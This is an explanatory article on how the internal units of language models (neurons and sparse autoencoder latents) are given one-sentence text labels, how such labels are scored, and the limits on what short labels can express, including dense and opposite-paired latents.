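# What one-sentence descriptions of neural features can and cannot express

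## Neural features, their text labels and how labels are scored

Feature labelling means describing the internal units of a language model in short phrases, such as "references to London". It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks. People wrote the first labels by hand. Since 2023 other language models have written most of them, because there are millions of units, too many for people to label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, lets visitors search 50 million units, partly by the meaning of their labels. Researchers therefore base much of what they believe about a unit on one sentence. Whether one sentence is enough depends on what the units are, how the sentence is produced and how researchers check it.

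### Neurons

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector, which the model's layers revise one after another. A neuron is one coordinate of this internal activity, and its value at a given token is its activation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "neuron" for units in the feed-forward part of a layer. This part multiplies a token's vector by a matrix $W_1$, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix $W_2$. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron, and it counts as active when it is positive. Its size at a given token is its activation strength.

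Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The most famous example, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons and uses the same neuron for many concepts.

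In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how common polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks superposition was the wrong interpretation of the famous vision examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function. He concedes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is compatible with a neuron responding to quite different things on different occasions. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai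 (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at each token to keep its predictions almost intact. The number grows with model size, about twentyfold from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model. This is evidence against calling whole networks clean, but it doesn't bear on the 90% estimate for single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

The worry about polysemantic neurons led researchers to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few active directions out of many thousands. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

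$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $f(x)$ whose entries are never negative and mostly zero, since the function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by its own direction and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while a sparsity constraint keeps the number of non-zero entries small. Each entry of $f(x)$ is called a latent, and like a neuron it has an activation at every token.

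A toy model has two neurons and an SAE with three latents. The decoder directions are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder rows are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0). Every encoder bias is −0.2, the decoder bias is zero, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the neurons have the values (3, 2.8) at the token "London", the encoder computes 2.9 − 0.2 = 2.7 for the first latent, 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for the second and −3 − 0.2 = −3.2 for the third, so $f(x)$ is (2.7, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2.7 × (1, 1) = (2.7, 2.7), with a squared error of 0.1. If the neurons have the values (3, −2.8) at a semicolon, the same arithmetic gives an $f(x)$ of (0, 2.7, 0). The first neuron's value is 3 at both tokens and so doesn't distinguish them, but a different latent is active at each.

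Density is the share of tokens on which a unit is active. Most latents have low density. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports median densities of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10% for three types of SAE. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

Researchers still label neurons as well as SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. "Feature" is the general word for a described unit of either kind.

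### From texts to a sentence

The standard labelling procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project. It involves a subject model, whose neurons are studied, an explainer, which writes the labels, and a simulator, which tests them. The subject was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran 50,000 texts through the subject and kept, for each neuron, the 20 on which it was most active. GPT-4 received these texts with the activation at each token and wrote a short explanation. In a second call, GPT-4 used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some evaluation texts. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

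Later versions mostly keep this plan and change the details. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, replaced the list of numbers with markers around the most active tokens. In three of its sample texts, the markers enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so an explainer can infer a label such as "common English idioms". One of Neuronpedia's explainers uses the 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten tokens whose probability the feature raises most. Developers have also pushed for shorter descriptions. In May 2025 Neuronpedia told another of its explainers to be more concise and to leave out openings like "phrases related to", and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits its descriptions to 20 words.

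A feature's label depends heavily on which texts the explainer receives. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature and compared ways of picking them. Excerpts with only the highest activations produced concise, specific labels that did not fit the feature's weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths produced broader labels, which were sometimes too broad to be informative. The researchers also expected such short excerpts to work poorly for features that stay active over long stretches of text.

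Bills and colleagues at OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect, and the team acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply as subject models got larger. The poor scores were partly due to GPT-4, which generated the labels. It wrote worse labels than people did, and its labels improved when the team had it revise them using counterexamples.

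The team also warned that a neuron may have complex behaviour that is "impossible to describe succinctly". It might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Labelling such a neuron would run into an expressive limit, meaning a failure that no label of the allowed length could avoid. A low score alone does not show whether a neuron has reached this limit or the explainer missed a good label. OpenAI also pointed out that its labels described only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, but its label would be "full stops" in either case.

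In one of their experiments, the team started from random directions in a layer's activity rather than neurons. They had GPT-4 label each direction, adjusted the direction to fit the label's predictions better, and repeated this several times. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Short labels can evidently fit some directions well. But the procedure selected these directions for being easy to label, so the result does not show that the model itself uses them.

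### Scores based on activations

Simulation is the original score and compares predicted with actual activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula in OpenAI's code, a Pearson correlation over all tokens $t$ of all evaluation texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

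where $a_t$ is the actual activation, $\hat a_t$ the simulated one, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Correlation ignores scale: if the true values are 0, 0, 8, 0, a simulator that predicts 0, 0, 4, 0 still scores 1. Since most neurons are rarely active, random texts alone would contain few activations to predict, so researchers usually mix them with the texts on which the feature is most active.

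Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a classifier that sorts texts by whether they activate the feature. Two quantities describe its errors. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the label predicts. EleutherAI illustrates them with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a collection has 100 occurrences of "stop", of which ten follow "don't" and ten follow "won't". The label "the word stop" predicts activation on all 100, including the 20 where the feature is active, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The label "stop after don't" predicts only ten, all correctly, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

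In detection, a scorer model receives the label and a whole text and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. EleutherAI's version uses 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random texts in which the feature is inactive. Because the groups differ in size, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on non-activating texts, so guessing gives 0.5.

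In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. In EleutherAI's set-up, some texts have the correct tokens marked and others have randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. In one of their examples, the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. In another, a long label that began by mentioning proper and common nouns for people, places and ideas scored 0.68 and 0.56.

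The same paper introduced two cheaper tests that also separate activating from non-activating texts. Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes activating texts more predictable to a language model. Embedding scoring converts the label and texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the label. When human raters judged 81 labels against texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. Detection and fuzzing are popular partly because they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

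### Tests by steering

All these scores concern the texts on which a feature is active, whereas steering tests how the feature affects the model's output. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to steer a latent. A researcher raises or lowers its value, runs the decoder, puts the altered activity back into the model and observes how the output changes.

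Paulo and colleagues turned this into an intervention score. They have the model continue a prompt $x$ once normally, producing a text $g$, and once with the feature altered, producing a text $i$. The scorer model then estimates how probable the label $z$ is in the light of each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\,\big].$$

The score is high if the altered text makes the label much more probable than the normal text does. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only between interventions of equal strength.

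Some features look quite different under this test. One latent in the model Gemma 2 9B has a detection score of only 0.6, yet when active it makes the model produce words associated with reputation. EleutherAI found a feature in a smaller model, Pythia, that was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. Its explainer could not explain the feature until it received the list of tokens that the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself". Conversely, a label can have a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role, according to an earlier audit that Chen cites.

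### Who uses which score

Simulation had the longest record by late 2025, when Feldhus and Kopf listed eleven studies under it, but the most widely used tools now rely on detection and fuzzing. Delphi, a software library released by Paulo and colleagues, runs both. Neuronpedia offers fuzzing using EleutherAI's code. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, gives its scorer unmarked texts, as in detection. Individual papers also adapt the tests. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the scorer has to find the five activating texts in a shuffled set of ten. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, it sorts 50 texts into bands by activation strength. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, combines detection and simulation with a third test, in which a model uses the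 description to write new texts that should activate the neuron. It reports 95% detection accuracy when the contrasting texts are random. Such figures are hard to compare between papers because the choice of texts, explainer and wording affects scores more than the SAE's design does, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

### Features that strain a short label

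Four kinds of feature are hard to label in one sentence, whichever of these scores is used. Dense features are active on so many tokens that their activating texts may have no topic in common. Other features change meaning with activation strength, so a label based on the strongest examples is wrong about the weaker ones. Some features change meaning with the surrounding text. In examples from Sun and colleagues, a pair of latents seemed to track casino facts and the search for a buyer in one passage, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Finally, some features combine several concepts, like the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and their only accurate label may be a list.

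## What a one-sentence label can and cannot state

Whether a sentence can describe such features depends on what it states about them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed a definition strict enough to test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

### Labels as sets of strings

On their account, a label $E$ denotes a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. "Years between 2000 and 2003" denotes a set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and every other way of referring to those years. The set is infinite, so a test has to use a finite sample of it. The label then amounts to a claim about a neuron $a$. For every string $q$ in a test collection $Q$,

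$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!].$$

In words, the neuron is active on all the strings that the label denotes and on no others. Precision and recall measure how far this is from true. If $T_Q$ is the set of strings in $Q$ that belong to $[\![E]\!]$ and also activate the neuron, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T_Q|}{|\{q\in Q : q\in[\![E]\!]\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T_Q|}{|\{q\in Q : a(q)>0\}|}.$$

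Their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, combines the two into one number.

Suppose we test the label about years on the strings "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "pizza" and "$5.75", and the neuron is active on all of them except "2001". The label predicts four activations, of which three occur, so its precision is 3/4. The neuron is active on five strings, of which the label predicts three, so its recall is 3/5. The F1 score is 2/3.

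This gives expressiveness an exact meaning. A feature is expressible in $n$ words if some label of at most $n$ words has a precision and recall of 1. Few features will pass so strict a test, and a graded version is more useful: the highest F1 score that any label of at most $n$ words could reach,

$$F^*_n(a) = \max_{|E|\le n} F_1(a,E).$$

The score of an actual label is only a lower bound on this number, because a better label may exist. The definition also ignores how strongly a neuron activates, so values of 0.1 and 10 both count as active, and it takes surrounding text into account only if the test strings include it.

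### An audit of GPT-2 XL's best labels

Huang and colleagues applied their definition to the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels, the top 0.6%, while OpenAI had announced only that there were "over 1,000".

The researchers tested each label on two kinds of sentence. To find activations that the label wrongly predicts, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label denotes and put each into a sentence. To find activations that the label misses, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the label covered them. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid. For labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly, they used a small program to check coverage instead.

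On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. About a third of the activations they predicted did not occur, and they missed half of those that did. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero. Labels about the form of words had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The simulation score did not indicate which of the 300 labels were accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 came from a narrow band of high scores, which would weaken any correlation.

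A second part of the audit tested whether the model uses the neurons to represent the labelled concept. In a hypothetical example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers then rerun the prompt, but give the chosen neurons the values they have on "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tasks on GPT-2 XL, for example with sentences that end in the name of a country's capital. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, places and other concepts that account for 27% of all the labels. Swapping the values of the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept worked about as well as swapping those of random neurons, except for labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens did much better than either. The researchers found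 no task in which swapping a single neuron's value changed the model's behaviour, so part of the failure comes from treating single neurons as units, not from their labels.

Reading a label as a set of strings ignores what the neuron does, a limitation OpenAI had acknowledged in its own labels. The label "numerical values" might fit both an early neuron that detects numbers and a later one that compares two of them.

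### Vague wording

Huang and colleagues doubt that English is the right medium for labels, because it is vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. For example, it is unclear whether GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Many labels have the form "$E$, specifically $E'$", where $E'$ is a narrower concept within $E$, and a reader cannot tell whether to expect activations on the rest of $E$. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Even the label about years is ambiguous, since "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the end years.

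The researchers acknowledge that the same looseness makes language efficient. Speakers can describe almost anything with a modest stock of words because they stretch and narrow the meanings to suit the context. "Related to London" covers the Thames, the Tube and Big Ben in three words, where an exact list might fill a page. But someone searching 300,000 stored labels can't ask what a label was meant to cover, as a listener could in conversation. The researchers consider a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but readers would need training to use it, and the researchers think an existing programming language may then serve better.

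The researchers removed ambiguous sentences from the audit's tests, so vagueness doesn't explain the labels' poor precision (0.64) and recall (0.50). Vagueness is a further problem, and often an easy one to fix. For example, "Full stops only" is shorter than "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and has only one meaning.

### How many patterns a short label can distinguish

Better wording cannot give every possible feature its own one-sentence label, because there are far more possible features than labels. Suppose a label has 15 words and each word carries about 10 bits of information, equivalent to a free choice among 1,024 words. There are then at most $2^{150}$ different labels, or about $10^{45}$. The simplest kind of feature depends only on the current token and is either on or off. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $2^{50{,}000}$ possible features of this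 kind, and labels can single out at most one in $2^{49{,}850}$ of them. Including context and activation strength would only increase the number of possible features.

Almost all possible patterns therefore have no 15-word description, in English or in any other language with the same number of bits per word. A different language changes which patterns have short descriptions, but not how many do.

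Larger patterns can also need longer descriptions. There are about $2^{134}$ ways to choose ten tokens out of 50,000, so 150 bits are enough to specify any ten, however unrelated. There are about $2^{1{,}036}$ ways to choose a hundred, so specifying an arbitrary hundred would take more than 100 words at 10 bits each. A short label for a large set has to use something its members share, as "capital cities" does.

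There is reason to expect that many of the features models learn are among the rare patterns with short descriptions. A model learns from text that people wrote, and much of what helps to predict such text already has a name. A feature also cannot follow just any pattern, because it responds to a direction in the model's activation space, where related tokens tend to lie close together. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* had language models turn the descriptions of some SAE latents into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns for text. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with F1 scores of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check shows that many of these latents have accurate short descriptions. The others may have them too, since a narrower label of the same length might have fitted.

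Actual labels also come nowhere near the 150-bit ceiling. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE latents that researchers had labelled by hand. They had used only 235 different labels, with an average length of three words, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. If $n_E$ is the number of latents with label $E$ and $N$ is the total, then a label supplies on average

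$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_E \frac{n_E}{N}\log_2 n_E$$

bits of information about which latent it belongs to. Here $\log_2 722$ is about 9.5 and $I$ is 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits mean that a reader who knows the label is still choosing among about seven latents.

McCann treats every shared label as a failure to identify the feature. This is too strict under the set-of-strings definition, because two latents in different layers that are active on the same text should have the same label. But some of the "plural nouns" latents do differ. According to the annotators' notes, one is active only in algebra, another only in scientific contexts, and another in several languages. The label "plural nouns in algebra" is only four words long, so in these cases the difference was lost because of the labelling convention.

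### Three causes of a bad label

A label can be bad for three reasons. The explainer may have missed a good short label. English may have no short wording for a pattern that is simple in other terms. Or the feature may have no compact pattern, so that a full description in any medium would be a long list. The last two are limits on what a label can express. A new word or a formula can fix the second problem but not the third, because a list of unrelated items can't be shortened.

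The best-known example of a missed label comes from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which Leo Gao found a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports that an explanation covering every "stop" gets a high score for this neuron. Like the label "the word stop" in EleutherAI's illustration, that explanation has good recall and poor precision. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of interpretability and expect it to get worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are sparser and more specific. The five-word label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" describes the neuron well, so the failure was not in English but in the explainer, which missed that label, and in the score, which rated the broader one highly.

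Sometimes the explainer cannot determine the right label from the texts available. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a hypothetical latent that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the collection of texts contains "Tom" only after "Hello", nothing in it distinguishes the true condition from the simpler label "Tom". That label would even get a perfect score, because the scoring texts come from the same collection.

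Researchers have found other labels that misdescribe what a feature responds to. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had been labelled just "belt". *SAEExplainer* (2026) corrects the label "third-person singular verbs" to the word "Hates" in film titles. In the GPT-2 XL audit, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to days only after "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, was just as active on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". A label for the size of a change, large or small, would have been no longer than the original. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels that missed activations and found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of the labelled concept.

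Puri and colleagues built their method, FADE, to tell bad labels from bad features. In one test, a language model writes new texts from the label alone, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. In another, they check whether the ordinary texts that strongly activate the feature are only those that contain the labelled concept. The "belt" label failed the first test because sentences about belts did not activate the feature. It did well on the second because the texts that did activate the feature mentioned belts. This combination suggests that the feature responds to a specific concept but the label describes it imprecisely. A feature that reacts strongly to "each", but also to many general words with no evident connection, did poorly on both tests.

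The feature for "each" may have no compact pattern, but the researchers' test does not establish this, because it penalises any activation outside the labelled concept, including ones that a few more words would have covered. In the GPT-2 XL audit, most of the missed activations were unrelated to the label but formed coherent concepts of their own. A neuron that responds to several concepts might need a label of the form "A or B", which is short for two or three concepts but too long for twenty.

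The evidence for the three causes is therefore uneven. Finding a good label proves that the explainer missed it, but if every label tried is bad, a good one may still exist. The counting argument proves that some patterns have no short label, but it doesn't identify any real features among them.

### New words for model concepts

When a pattern is simple for a model but has no name in English, researchers can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs such new words, or neologisms, on the premise that people and models divide up the world differently. Their examples come from board games. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move, and the general idea behind the move still has no agreed description. In chess, other researchers extracted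 unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, which shows that people can learn concepts they had no words for.

Hewitt and colleagues add that a familiar word can mislead readers. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name may lead readers to assume that the neuron's concept of sentiment is the same as the human one. A new word such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has examined.

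People usually explain something new with a longer description rather than a new word, so one could object that existing words are enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, though perhaps a "long and cumbersome one". They reply that without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time and could not form words like "houseboat". If the only adequate description of a feature is long, it won't fit in a one-sentence label. A new word would shorten the label but move the description into a dictionary, or into whatever training teaches the word, and the label would be useless to a reader who hasn't learned the word. Hewitt and colleagues also note that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

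Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen once models can do things that people cannot. Others might hope that models will come to share human concepts as they improve, which would make new words unnecessary.

So far, researchers have mostly taught new words to models rather than people. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added one token at a time to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only the new token's vector. Each training prompt ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, and was paired with responses that had the intended property, such as brevity or flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word with the model's description, and measured whether the responses still had the property.

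This experiment comes close to measuring what a short description loses. Averaged over seven properties, the new word reproduced 92% of the difference between ordinary responses and the training examples. An English paragraph that another model condensed from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word reproduced 83%, and the best single English synonym Gemma offered reproduced 39%. For one property, frequent use of the word "like", the new word reproduced 103% and the paragraph 32%.

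Some of the synonyms worked without making sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. As a label, it would be short and would have the right effect on a model, but people would not understand what it meant.

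Plain English works well for properties that English can name. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to children, and compared each with an ordinary written instruction. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap to the training examples and the instruction closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 85.7% and the word 69.2%. When the researchers used both words in one request, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. This casts some doubt on the claim that new words can combine as freely as old ones, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success with words that they trained together.

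These comparisons cannot show whether models have concepts that English lacks. The researchers produced most of their training examples by describing the property to a model in English, so English can almost certainly express it. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new tokens from English definitions alone. Hewitt and colleagues ran a fairer test by training a new word for responses to which Gemini assigns an unusually high probability, a property with no everyday name. With the new word, 67% of responses had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But they did not compare the word with a written description, and they trained it on a pattern in responses, not on the activations of an internal feature.

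It is also uncertain whether a model can reliably translate a new word back into English. Hewitt acknowledges in his summary of this work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that nobody has worked out when such self-descriptions succeed. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found that the usual training, which uses requests for an answer of the new kind, rarely produces a word that works as a name. In 11 of 12 trials, the model fell short of their standard for recognising the concept in a text or comparing two texts by it. Training on direct questions about the concept worked much better. The researchers then used such questions to teach three models a word for reckless sports advice, and asked each model to give the word's meaning in one English word. Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and less often "risky" and "careless". Gemma gave verbs such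 as "understand" and "lied", and OLMo answered "entity" and "object".

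## Features active on a large share of all words

Dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, give a label more to predict than sparse ones do. Suppose a reader knows a feature's density $p$ and nothing else. The reader's uncertainty about whether the feature is active at a given token, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, the uncertainty about whether it is active on a given token is about 0.011 bits, because "inactive" is almost always the right guess. For a feature active on 30% of tokens, it is 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, a label could remove up to about 11 bits of uncertainty for the sparse feature and about 880 for the dense one.

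A dense feature doesn't necessarily need a longer label, since the reader can also see the text. From a single word like "nouns", the reader can work out whether the feature is active on each of hundreds of tokens. But a label that is only roughly right removes little of the reader's uncertainty. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of tokens, and its label is correct on 80% of the tokens where it is active and 80% of those where it is not. The label then predicts activation on 38% of all tokens, and the feature is active on 63% of these. On the other 62% of tokens, the feature is still active about 10% of the time. The reader's average uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to 0.65, a reduction of only about a quarter.

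### Scores at high density

High density also distorts some of the usual scores. The label "active on every token" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the density, so its F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

For a feature with density 0.001 this is 0.002, but for one with density 0.3 it is 0.46, even though the label is uninformative. At a density of 0.39 it reaches 0.56, the average for GPT-4's best labels in the audit of GPT-2 XL. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this flaw, since the same label scores 0.5, the chance level.

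Gao and colleagues ran into the problem when they described latents with short token patterns that could contain wildcards. In one of their SAEs, each token activated 512 of the 2,048 latents, so the average latent was active on 25% of tokens. These latents were easy to explain on average, because dense token patterns are "trivial to explain". Gao and colleagues treated this as a fault in their precision and recall, which measure whether a latent is active but not how strongly. They proposed a test that needs more computation. They used the descriptions to simulate the latents' values, ran the decoder on them, put the result back into the model and measured how much worse it predicted text. A description like "always active" does not reproduce changes in a latent's strength, so it should do badly on this test.

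Detection is difficult for a different reason: it needs texts in which the feature is inactive. If activations were independent across tokens, a feature with density 0.3 would be inactive throughout only about one in 90,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, and a feature with density 0.1 would be inactive throughout about 3% of them. Real activations cluster, so such excerpts are more common, but they are likely to be unusual texts and therefore a poor comparison for the rest.

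### Whether dense latents come from the model or the SAE

Researchers long suspected that dense latents were a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed all of the model's activity that any combination of the directions of an SAE's dense latents could produce, then trained a new SAE on what remained. If training itself created dense latents, the new SAE should have learned them again, but it learned hardly any. As a control, the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, and the new SAE learned many more dense latents. They got the same result with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

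The experiment shows that the model's activity causes dense latents, but it doesn't show that each one has a meaning. If activity varies strongly along a direction at most tokens, an SAE probably needs latents that are active often to represent it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

Some evidence also suggests that individual dense latents are the wrong thing to label. An earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. The dense latents of each SAE covered the same subspace, but the individual latents differed. Suppose a model represents two quantities, $A$ and $B$. One SAE might learn a direction for each, while another learns directions for $A+B$ and $A-B$. Both reconstruct the activity equally well, but only the first has latents with simple labels. For sparse features, the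 sparsity constraint favours the first solution. It has little effect on dense latents because they are so often active together, and Sun and colleagues suspect that many of them are mixtures like $A+B$ and $A-B$. If so, a better explainer would not help, because the problem is the choice of individual latents as the unit to label.

### Opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

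$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big(\text{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \text{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big),$$

where "sim" is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. If two latents have opposite encoder weights and opposite decoder directions, both similarities are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored more than 0.9. The trend also held for GPT-2 and for two types of SAE.

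The pairs arise because an SAE's activations cannot be negative. If a quantity can be above or below its usual value, one latent has to represent the upper side and another the lower. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when this happens for an idealised SAE that encodes a single number. The SAE adds a constant, the bias, to its output, and its latents make up the difference between the bias and the actual value. When the sparsity penalty is small, the total difference is smallest if the bias is the median. If a quantity has its minimum value at more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, all other values lie above it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two opposite latents. Neither can be active on more than half of all tokens, which fits the densities of 10% to 50% that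 researchers usually report for dense latents.

This matters for labelling because the standard procedure gives each latent its own label. If the underlying quantity is position in the text, the two labels have to be something like "early in the text" and "late in the text", with a vague boundary at the median. A single label for the pair, such as "position in the text, from early to late", would be more accurate without being longer.

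### What dense latents represent

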